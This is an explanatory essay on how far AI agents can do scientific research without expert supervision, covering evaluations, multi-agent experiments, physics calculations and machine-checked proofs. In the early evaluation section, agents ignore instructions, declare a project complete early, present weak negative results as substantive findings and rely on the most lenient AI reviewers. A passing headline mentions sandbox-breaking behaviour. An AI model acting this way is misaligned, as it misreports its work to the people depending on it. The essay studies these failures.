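Most scientific questions don't come with a score, so Kirgis and colleagues devised the shadow evaluation to test agents on them. An agent takes on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. The team ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and full web access.

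The agents did all the engineering without human help. They set up their own machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. But the authors confidently rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started well, proposing directions close to those the human authors had taken. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, reports that the reviewers found these directions impressive. But the agents then tested the ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, got negative results and dropped the ideas. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. A test on too little data can easily miss a real effect, so its failure is weak evidence that the idea was wrong, but the agents presented such failures as substantive findings.

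In the terms of the formula, *p*ⁿ was high and *r* was low. Better programming would have done little for either paper.

Some of these failures could be fixed without an expert. The agents ignored limits on length and instructions about how long to explore, and both finished early. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, and that one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. A program could have prevented that agent from stopping early.

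The agents obtained reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the problems in these two papers before the human experts did. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents generally responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, rather than doing something more sensible, such as starting again with better data. The AI reviewers were also too lenient. On one paper, the agent's reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the human reviewer rejected outright, and according to R&D World, the agents relied too heavily on the most lenient of their outside tools.

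Two papers in one field can't establish how often agents fail. The two reviewers, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, also co-wrote the study, knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias. They chose this method partly because anonymous peer review is unreliable too. When NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. They list Opus 5 and Fable 5, both newer than the main model they used, for follow-up tests.

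Du and Chung (2026) got more encouraging results in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* by changing how the agents work together. Their system, Station, runs six agents on three companies' models, including two on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent chooses its own direction, reads the others' papers and runs experiments. Another AI agent supervises them and makes each one submit a proposal and stick with it for a minimum period. The system also regularly prompts the agents to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. No person intervenes during a run.

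Du and Chung tested whether AI agents could rediscover the findings of three papers presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They gave the agents each paper's main question and experimental set-up, without web access. They had divided each paper's findings into about ten parts beforehand and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average. OpenAI's Codex, working as a team of agents, recovered 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2, an earlier automated research system, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%.

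Some of the agents may have been trained on these papers, since one was presented at ICLR 2025. That probably explains little of Station's lead, because the rival systems used the same model families and recovered only 6% to 19% of that paper's findings, compared with Station's 76%.

The supervising agent and the regular prompts address one of the failures in the shadow evaluations, the tendency to drop a hard question after one bad result. When Du and Chung removed both features from the task based on the 2025 paper, the share recovered fell from 76% to 58%. Neither feature contained any knowledge of the subject, so a rule against giving up early apparently replaced some of what an expert supervisor would contribute. Even without the two features, Station did far better than the other systems, so other parts of its design must matter more.

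Station's weaknesses are closer to what Karamanis describes. Its agents easily found simple patterns but often failed to build on them. In the 2025 paper, human researchers found that an AI system playing a box-pushing game plans its moves both forwards from the present and backwards from the goal. Station's agents found traces of planning inside the system but missed this explanation. On the task that gave them the most freedom, they recovered only 42% of the findings. Du and Chung also report that the agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers found uninteresting.

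The percentages measure how many true findings the agents reached, but they don't count any false ones the agents also reported. This limitation matters more for supervision, because a scientist who received a Station report on a new question would have to tell true findings from false ones without an original paper to check them against.

### A community of 936 agents

A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. Thirty-five laboratories supplied 936 agents and chose their models, broad themes and budgets. The agents picked their own hypotheses, designs and analyses. They published 936 studies with code and data, typically leading one each, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. All the work was computational, and much of it was about AI.

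Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people, without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
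| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents scored higher than people on the things a supervisor is supposed to guarantee, and slightly lower on having interesting ideas. That seems to count against Karamanis, but the judges could have missed errors in the code, because Times Higher Education describes the ratings as based on text. It also reports the organisers' finding that agents overlooked errors in the experimental code when they reviewed each other from the manuscript alone. A paper can describe careful controls precisely even when its code does something else. Schwartz's draft with the faked uncertainty band would probably have scored well for rigour too.

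Running the code exposed many more problems. One laboratory set up a journal whose AI editors and reviewers had to rerun the experiments and check the data as well as read the paper. Kiến Thức reports that testing important criticisms this way reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Somebody had already raised a serious objection in each of those cases, so they were presumably worse than average, and the figure doesn't show how many of the rest of the 936 studies would have held up to the same checks. It does suggest that AI reviewers who only read a paper can miss that its main conclusion is badly wrong.

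Agents apparently also ran the check that exposed these errors, with no human expert reviewing each paper. This is evidence against the expertise claim, at least for research in which someone can rerun the whole experiment on a computer. The agents also found significant errors in papers that people had published. However, it is uncertain how much human help the agents had. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories reported their own involvement and nobody fully verified it.

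The gap in novelty was larger when the organisers counted new ideas instead of averaging scores. They found a new method, concept or problem in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' papers. Left to themselves, the agents mostly studied small, freely available models and made minor changes to existing benchmarks. This may partly reflect their budgets, because small models are cheap to study. The organisers expect stronger models to remove many of the coding and execution errors, but they think that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on people. The first prediction is an extrapolation from steady progress in programming. There is no similar trend to support the second, because this was a single experiment with one generation of models.

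Humans can also influence an agent's choice of question with very little effort. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system in which an agent finds its own question, does the study on a laptop and revises the paper after a different company's model has rerun the analysis. The instructions described the research area in only a sentence or two, but across 13 trial runs the agent's topics varied widely with the wording. Fujimura settled on wording about applying a new technology to a problem in society, then reported all five final runs, which avoids the common problem of showing only the successes. Every run produced a complete paper without human research input, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of the main conference. But those reviewers read only the papers, and the alphaXiv results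 give good reason to doubt verdicts reached that way.

### Long calculations in physics

The best evidence for agents working alone on hard problems comes from theoretical physics, the field Karamanis was writing about. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in his old subfield. He wanted a problem that people knew how to solve but that seemed out of reach because it needed so much computation. He reports in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that Claude met the challenge within about a month.

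The calculation was of particle scattering in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of quarks that physicists use as a testing ground. They compute scattering as a series of ever smaller corrections, numbered by loops. Each loop usually takes far more work than the last, and Claude reached nine loops.

Anthropic announced two further results in *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (November 2026). Both rely on holographic duality, the idea that a quantum theory without gravity can describe certain universes that have gravity. Physicists can then answer questions about black holes by doing calculations in the theory without gravity.

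The first problem goes back to 1983, when physicists showed that black holes form abruptly as a universe of this kind heats up, provided it is large. Whether the same happens in very small universes depends on the N=4 theory when its particles interact weakly. In 2003 physicists worked out which calculation would settle the matter, but it was too laborious to finish. Near the transition, it comes down to a formula of roughly this form:

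*S*(*u*) = *a* *u*² + *b* *u*⁴

Here *u* is a quantity that is zero in the cool phase and positive in the hot one, *a* falls as the temperature rises, and the system settles where *S* is lowest. If *b* is positive, the lowest point moves gradually away from zero once *a* becomes negative. If *b* is negative, the curve rises to a hump and then drops again at larger *u*, so the system eventually jumps from one side of the hump to the other. This jump corresponds to the sudden appearance of a black hole. Whether the change is gradual or sudden therefore depends on the sign of *b*, which only shows up in a three-loop calculation.

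According to *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр* (2026), Claude obtained *b* = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ², where λ measures how strongly the particles interact. Because *b* is negative, the transition is abrupt in small universes too. The hump corresponds to a small, unstable black hole, and the point beyond it to a large, stable one. The result doesn't prove that the transition stays abrupt at every interaction strength in between.

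Several copies of Claude worked on separate pieces of the calculation while another model coordinated them. They checked the pieces with independent programs and methods, and compared the results with exact solutions and earlier publications. They had only one method for some coefficients in one part, but according to the preprint, any error there would be too small to change the sign of *b*.

This approach addresses much of the worry about long chains of steps, because if two methods share no code, an error in either would normally make their results disagree. The chance of an unnoticed error therefore grows more slowly with the length of the calculation. Agreement is less reassuring if both methods start from the same wrong assumption, as when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms in Schwartz's project. Checking the results against exact solutions helps rule that out, because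 exact solutions don't depend on the model's assumptions.

The second problem concerns the modular bootstrap, a technique that uses consistency conditions to rule out candidate theories of quantum gravity in a simplified universe. Physicists have used it for more than 15 years. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model found the exact limit of what the technique can achieve.

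Anthropic claims, according to Help Net Security, that Fable 5.2 completed the first calculation "largely on its own", but a physicist set the task and tested the answer against known special cases. If the model chose its own cross-checks, it did something that Schwartz had to do for Claude Opus 4.5 less than a year earlier. If the physicist chose them, his expertise was still part of the process, but only at the beginning and end. Either way, he supervised Fable 5.2 far less than Schwartz supervised Opus 4.5.

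The result also calls for caution because the company that makes the model announced it, and the first calculation appeared as a preprint without independent review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) notes that the preprint names only an internal Claude research model and gives no version, so readers can't confirm from it that the publicly available model did the work. In mathematics, agents can go further without a human check. For example, a computer has verified a proof of a conjecture from 1979, but no human mathematician has, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

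If these physics results hold up, an agent can now carry out a long calculation with little help when the question is precise, the method is known in outline and there are exact results to compare with. Physicists had chosen the nine-loop problem and the 2003 calculation, and already knew why the answers would matter. In later work, Schwartz instead let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations that came out of this. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often technically correct but of little scientific interest at first, and Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

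## Does machine-checked proof replace the expert in mathematics?

The copies of Claude that worked on black holes compared independent methods, which can still share a false assumption. Mathematicians have a stricter check, because a small program can verify every step of a formal proof written in Lean. The program applies fixed rules, so a plausible error is no more likely to pass than a crude one. Mathematics should therefore be the field most able to do without expert supervisors, if any can.

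### What Lean checks

A formal proof has three parts. The definitions fix what each term means, the statement is the claim, and the proof derives the claim from the definitions, the axioms of mathematics and theorems that Lean has already checked. Most projects take their basic definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that its users maintain.

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that if you count up from 1 and stop anywhere from 2 onwards, the numbers with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three prime factors, an odd number. The number 10 has two, an even number, and 1 has none, which also counts as even. The conjecture is false, but it first fails at 906,150,257, where the numbers with an even count outnumber the others by one.

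Someone might write the conjecture in Lean like this:

```
theorem odds_lead (n : ℕ) : oddCount n - evenCount n ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The definitions of `oddCount` and `evenCount`, which count the odd and even numbers up to *n*, would come earlier in the file. The statement is between the second colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. This proof just cites the library theorem that every natural number is at least 0. The kernel, the program that checks the proof, applies that theorem to the difference between the two counts and accepts the proof because the result matches the statement.

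Lean therefore accepts a one-line proof of what looks like a false conjecture. The statement uses ℕ, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because none of them is negative, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. At 906,150,257 the difference should be −1, but in Lean it is 0, which is at least 0. The theorem is therefore true whichever kind is ahead. The correct way to write Pólya's conjecture is `evenCount n ≤ oddCount n` for *n* of 2 or more, which has no valid proof.

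Passing the check therefore guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions, but not that it means what the mathematician intended. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* mentions two other problems, which are easier to catch. A file can add its own axioms, and so assume something it should prove, or it can contain shortcuts such as `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, so a program can check for both.

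Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short, invalid proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The usual protection is to run a proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Bugs probably matter more when agents write proofs than when people do, since an agent that tries thousands of variations until one passes could stumble on a bug.

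A check this strict keeps errors from accumulating in long proofs. If an agent got 99.99% of its lines right and nobody noticed the rest, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 1,700 errors. Lean identifies the invalid steps and the agent can retry them until they pass, so a longer proof takes more computing time but is no less reliable.

### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

The early results show how much work experts had to do when proofs were not in Lean. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia writes and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. In December 2025 the company ran it on 700 problems listed as open from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Most of the answers that experts could judge were wrong, and only 6.5% were useful, so the experts had to set aside about 14 answers for each one they could use. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, counts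 13 problems as addressed. Five had seemingly new solutions, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature.

A month later, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, solved several Erdős problems. Lean confirmed that the proofs were valid, but not that they were new. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, points out that one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team. Problem 728 was the first whose solution mathematicians recognised as both new and found by AI alone. But according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem as posted was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Someone had to choose an interpretation before a valid proof could settle the problem.

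In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten problems from their current research. Most assessors accepted Aletheia's answers to six of them, and expert reviewers judged about five of an OpenAI model's answers correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

Google DeepMind then solved nine Erdős problems with proofs in Lean, so a program could check them. In August OpenAI released ten further results, all with Lean proofs. Liu notes that they include a disproof of a well-known conjecture by Alain Connes, and that researchers in the field suspected that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. A Lean check can't confirm or rule out that suspicion, because it only tests whether a proof is valid.

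Writing a proof in Lean used to take so long that few people bothered. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quotes the mathematician Floris van Doorn as saying in 2025 that formalising a single textbook page took days or even weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, from the 1990s, is long and difficult.

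The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote and proved the intermediate statements, and checked the ones other agents wrote.

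This division of labour was safer than it sounds. If an agent misstated an intermediate theorem, the final proof could use only what had been proved, and the kernel would reject any step that needed more. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses had to be right, and in this case a person could check them with school mathematics. Anyone who wanted to reuse an intermediate theorem under its usual name would need to check its statement more closely.

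Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called Claude's formalisation of it an extraordinary achievement. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it, though a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Mathematicians had long accepted Wiles's proof, so Claude didn't have to find out whether the theorem was true.

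OpenAI's next, more ambitious result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

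They disagreed about whether it was the right result. Liu describes it as a proof for the equations with a force term, which represents something outside the fluid pushing on it. The Clay Institute's official wording allows a force in a proof that solutions break down, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this route to the prize a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle the dispute, because both versions of the problem are precise and people have to say which one they wanted solved.

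In November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof without the force, along with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part was still unpublished. A Lean library gives little assurance about a result that also depends on unpublished calculations.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the share with errors is probably higher, because hardly anyone could have read many of the manuscripts by then.

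OpenAI reviewed its work internally but missed mistakes. Liu and colleagues ran their own AI checker, OSVerify, on eleven of the preprints, each of which claimed progress on a central problem. It found a significant mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. In these cases, the model usually reached a correct conclusion but got part of the proof wrong. That might not matter to a reader who only wants the answer, but it would matter to someone who uses a faulty step in another proof.

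OSVerify checks proofs written in ordinary language. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and flags possible errors, and another checks whether each error is real. Liu's group compared it with simpler methods on sets of proofs already labeled valid or invalid. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems at the edge of what a model can handle, and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs each method caught.

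| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model acting as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judge could stay within the limit on false alarms only by accepting every proof. Even the best version missed more than a third of the invalid proofs on the research problems. Stronger models do better but still miss errors. Liu and two colleagues used AI to help prove the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Liu helped build OSVerify and chose these examples, so they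 may make it look better than it is, but the twelve earlier checks missed the error regardless of how good OSVerify is.

Another checker, an agent tested in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), rejected Aletheia's flawed answer to a First Proof problem in nine runs out of ten, though the researchers had first cut the answer down to the part that contained the main error. A careful reader who knows the subject can therefore still help check proofs written in ordinary language, but translating them into Lean would remove most of that work.

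### A proof that nobody has read

The clearest test came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

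The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed a joint announcement certifying that the theorem's statement and its proof were both correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent proof checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

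Welingelichte Kringen's *Riemann-hypothese bewezen met AI, claimt wiskundige* reports that the mathematician Kit Yates had warned that experts would first have to establish that the Lean statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. Most of this work was already done. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit their proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched Mathlib's version exactly.

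This is a difficult case for Karamanis's account, in which the supervisor has to sense that something is wrong. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments, so he couldn't have vouched for every step himself. Experts built Lean and Mathlib and wrote the definition, but no expert had to check this particular argument, so the expertise claim is false at least for the validity of a formal proof.

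Alpöge's steering may still have been essential. Liu describes a case where similar help was useful but not necessary. Three mathematicians guided GPT-6 Astra Pro through many rounds of conversation about a problem in algebraic geometry without solving it. Pharos, a system that Liu helped build, ran GPT-6 Astra as a group of agents and solved the problem in just under 20 hours with no human intervention. When experts gave Pharos hints at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours. A few runs on one problem can't show how often this happens, but here the way the agents were organised mattered more than the experts' advice.

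### Meaning, importance and explanation

The proof checker takes over one of the supervisor's jobs, deciding whether the argument is valid. Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement has the intended meaning, whether the result matters, and how to explain it. Models could conceivably take over these jobs too.

Meaning is the closest to a technical problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a model changes an argument while putting it into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra this false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1:

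*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² ≥ 0

The factorisation is wrong. It should be (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which really is never negative in that range. When asked to translate the argument, the model wrote a correct Lean proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the user's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper uses four extra derivatives of a function to control a certain quantity, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and is therefore weaker. They argue that the Lean check gives readers no reason to trust the paper's intermediate steps, so those still need ordinary peer review. They don't dispute the final theorem or claim that the written proof is wrong.

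They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can do in every case. This is a weak argument for keeping human experts, because it concerns every possible text and is little evidence of how often a model will misread an ordinary paper. People have to resolve the same ambiguities, and nobody expects them to manage every case either.

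Their paper contains some evidence that models can help. They told GPT-6 Astra that they were worried about one lemma and asked it to look for discrepancies. It found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes and traced it to the relevant lines of code. They had told it where to look, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem alone. But people can train and test models on comparing a sentence with a line of code. The comparison also gets easier as Mathlib grows. In a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single word, `RiemannHypothesis`, because the library already contains the definition. A theorem about a newly invented object needs a new definition, and someone who understands the object has to read that definition.

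Judging a result's importance is harder to automate, partly because mathematicians disagree about it. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions with an explicit counterexample, which a formal checker verified within a day. Liu says experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Mathematicians also disagree about OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Liu thinks many would be publishable in top journals if correct, but Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician at Eindhoven, told Omroep Brabant (*TU/e-wiskundige lost zestig jaar oud probleem op met AI*) that the problems were hardly known even to mathematicians.

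Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin as saying that AI had wiped out his research area. Terence Tao, another medallist, compared the AI companies to a guest who dumps raw carcasses on the table and declares the food problem solved. He was complaining that results arrive faster than anyone can use them, not that they are wrong.

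Models can already help develop ideas that people find interesting. Two mathematicians, Shelley and Bosch, were using the agent Pharos to improve bounds in two separate problems when Bosch suggested that both might fit a common framework. Within an hour, Pharos had found a definition that covered both and written a manuscript.

The most prominent results were poorly explained. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who uses AI himself, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript wasn't written for humans and would need serious rewriting before it taught them much. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, had also found it very hard to understand anything from it. Understanding matters for its own sake and for checking, because people who don't understand a result can hardly notice that it conflicts with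 something else they know.

Explanation may improve quickly, though. Verhoeff used AI to prove a 1965 conjecture about whether a row of dancers can swap neighbours to pass through every possible arrangement exactly once, with a few small detours. His first proof took about 150 pages and more than 100,000 lines of Lean. In September 2026 he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again from scratch. Within a few hours it had two new ideas, which led to a proof of under 30 pages and about 35,000 lines of Lean. The report describes the new proof as much clearer. Lean could confirm that both proofs were valid, but a reader had to judge which one explained more, and Verhoeff had already solved a simpler version of the problem himself in 2017.

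## Outside mathematics, can tests, experiments or other AI models do the checking?

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A biologist can't derive from axioms that a drug works, so she has to rely on other checks. A program can compare an agent's output with known answers, an experiment can test the agent's claim, and another model can look for mistakes in the agent's reasoning. Any of these could replace an expert if it caught as large a share of the errors as the expert does.

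### When the right numbers are enough

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. If the translated program always gives the right output, its users don't care how the compiler produced it. Automatic tests are then enough, as long as they cover the inputs that users will provide.

Experiments can also check predicted protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain. A regular competition called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein folds, but a chemist who wants to know where a drug might attach needs only the shape.

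CASP can show that AlphaFold is usually right, but not whether it is right about a new protein. AlphaFold therefore reports its own confidence. During training it compared its predictions with structures known from experiments and learned to estimate how closely the two would agree. For each amino acid it gives a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately it has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours. The public AlphaFold database tells users roughly how to read it:

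| pLDDT | How to use that part of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high confidence, usually good enough for detailed work |
| 70 to 90 | The path of the chain is probably right, but finer details may be wrong |
| 50 to 70 | Low confidence, so treat with caution |
| Below 50 | Don't rely on the shape. This part may have no fixed shape at all |

A second score, the predicted aligned error, can reveal a mistake that pLDDT can miss. It estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be if the predicted and real structures were lined up at another. Some proteins have two compact parts joined by a flexible link. If pLDDT is high within both parts but the predicted error between them is large, a user can trust the shape of each part but not their positions relative to each other.

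These scores let someone who couldn't predict a protein's shape herself decide when to pay for an experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data and found that some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong. But the scores work well enough for biologists to use them routinely, because AlphaFold could learn from a huge collection of known structures.

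Nobody has a comparable collection of scientific hypotheses marked right or wrong. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, describes calibrating confidence across open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. An agent's "90% confident" label helps a non-expert only if about nine in ten hypotheses with that label turn out to be true.

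An automatic test can also be a physical measurement. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes a system of models and laboratory robots intended to "eliminate the need for human intervention, judgement, and domain expertise". The system needs only a protein sequence and a way to measure success. Singh (2025) reports that it improved two enzymes in four weeks, making and testing fewer than 500 variants of each. One became 26 times as active, while the other became 16 times as active and its preference for the desired starting material rose 90-fold.

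This is good evidence that an agent can do without expert review when a measurement defines success. The system doesn't need an explanation of why a variant works, because the robots measure whether it does. But someone still has to choose the measurement. A variant that is 26 times as active in a test tube could be useless in a factory if it breaks down in the heat, and the system would not detect this unless it also measured heat stability.

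Reliable software can also prevent some of the errors an expert would otherwise have to catch. Luebbert and her team asked several agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models' results were not consistently accurate enough to build a dataset from. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a dedicated retrieval tool. A specialist might have spotted the missing sequences, but the tool makes that check unnecessary.

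### Right numbers from a wrong mechanism

Ptolemy's model of the Moon, from the second century, predicted the Moon's position in the sky quite well. But the combination of circles it used to do this brought the Moon almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. The Moon should have looked almost twice as wide when it was near, which it plainly doesn't. The model would have passed a test that compared only positions but failed one that checked apparent size.

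Nguyen's fudge factor passed its tests in the same way, by matching the numbers it had been tuned to. Scientists usually want to use a theory in conditions that nobody has tested yet, where a theory with the wrong mechanism can fail without warning. Automatic tests can reduce this risk if they include conditions and quantities that the agent never saw. But someone has to think of the right quantity to measure, such as the Moon's width. That may not always take an expert, since a model could list everything a theory predicts and compare each prediction with the available data. This would expose a wrong theory only if the data included something it predicts incorrectly.

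The choice of score can also mislead when an agent is looking for ideas. AutoDiscovery, a system from the research institute Ai2, searches datasets for statistically surprising patterns. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that some of its hypotheses made little biological or clinical sense until the cancer researchers using it added their own knowledge. A surprising pattern in medical records can come from how a hospital chose its patients. Rerunning the analysis won't expose that problem, because the pattern is in the data and the statistics are correct.

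### Cheap ideas and slow experiments

An experiment tests a claim against the world, so it can catch errors that no comparison with known answers would. Google DeepMind's essay argues that agents have made experiments scarcer relative to ideas. Agents can now easily produce hypotheses and candidate solutions in bulk, but cells still take time to grow and chemical reactions to finish. According to the essay, the gap between what agents propose and what laboratories can test is widening in most fields.

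The company's example of an easily generated idea comes from Co-Scientist, an agent system that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Penadés could recognise it as right only because his team had already done the work. A scientist who didn't know the answer would have received five plausible explanations and a good suggestion about which to test first.

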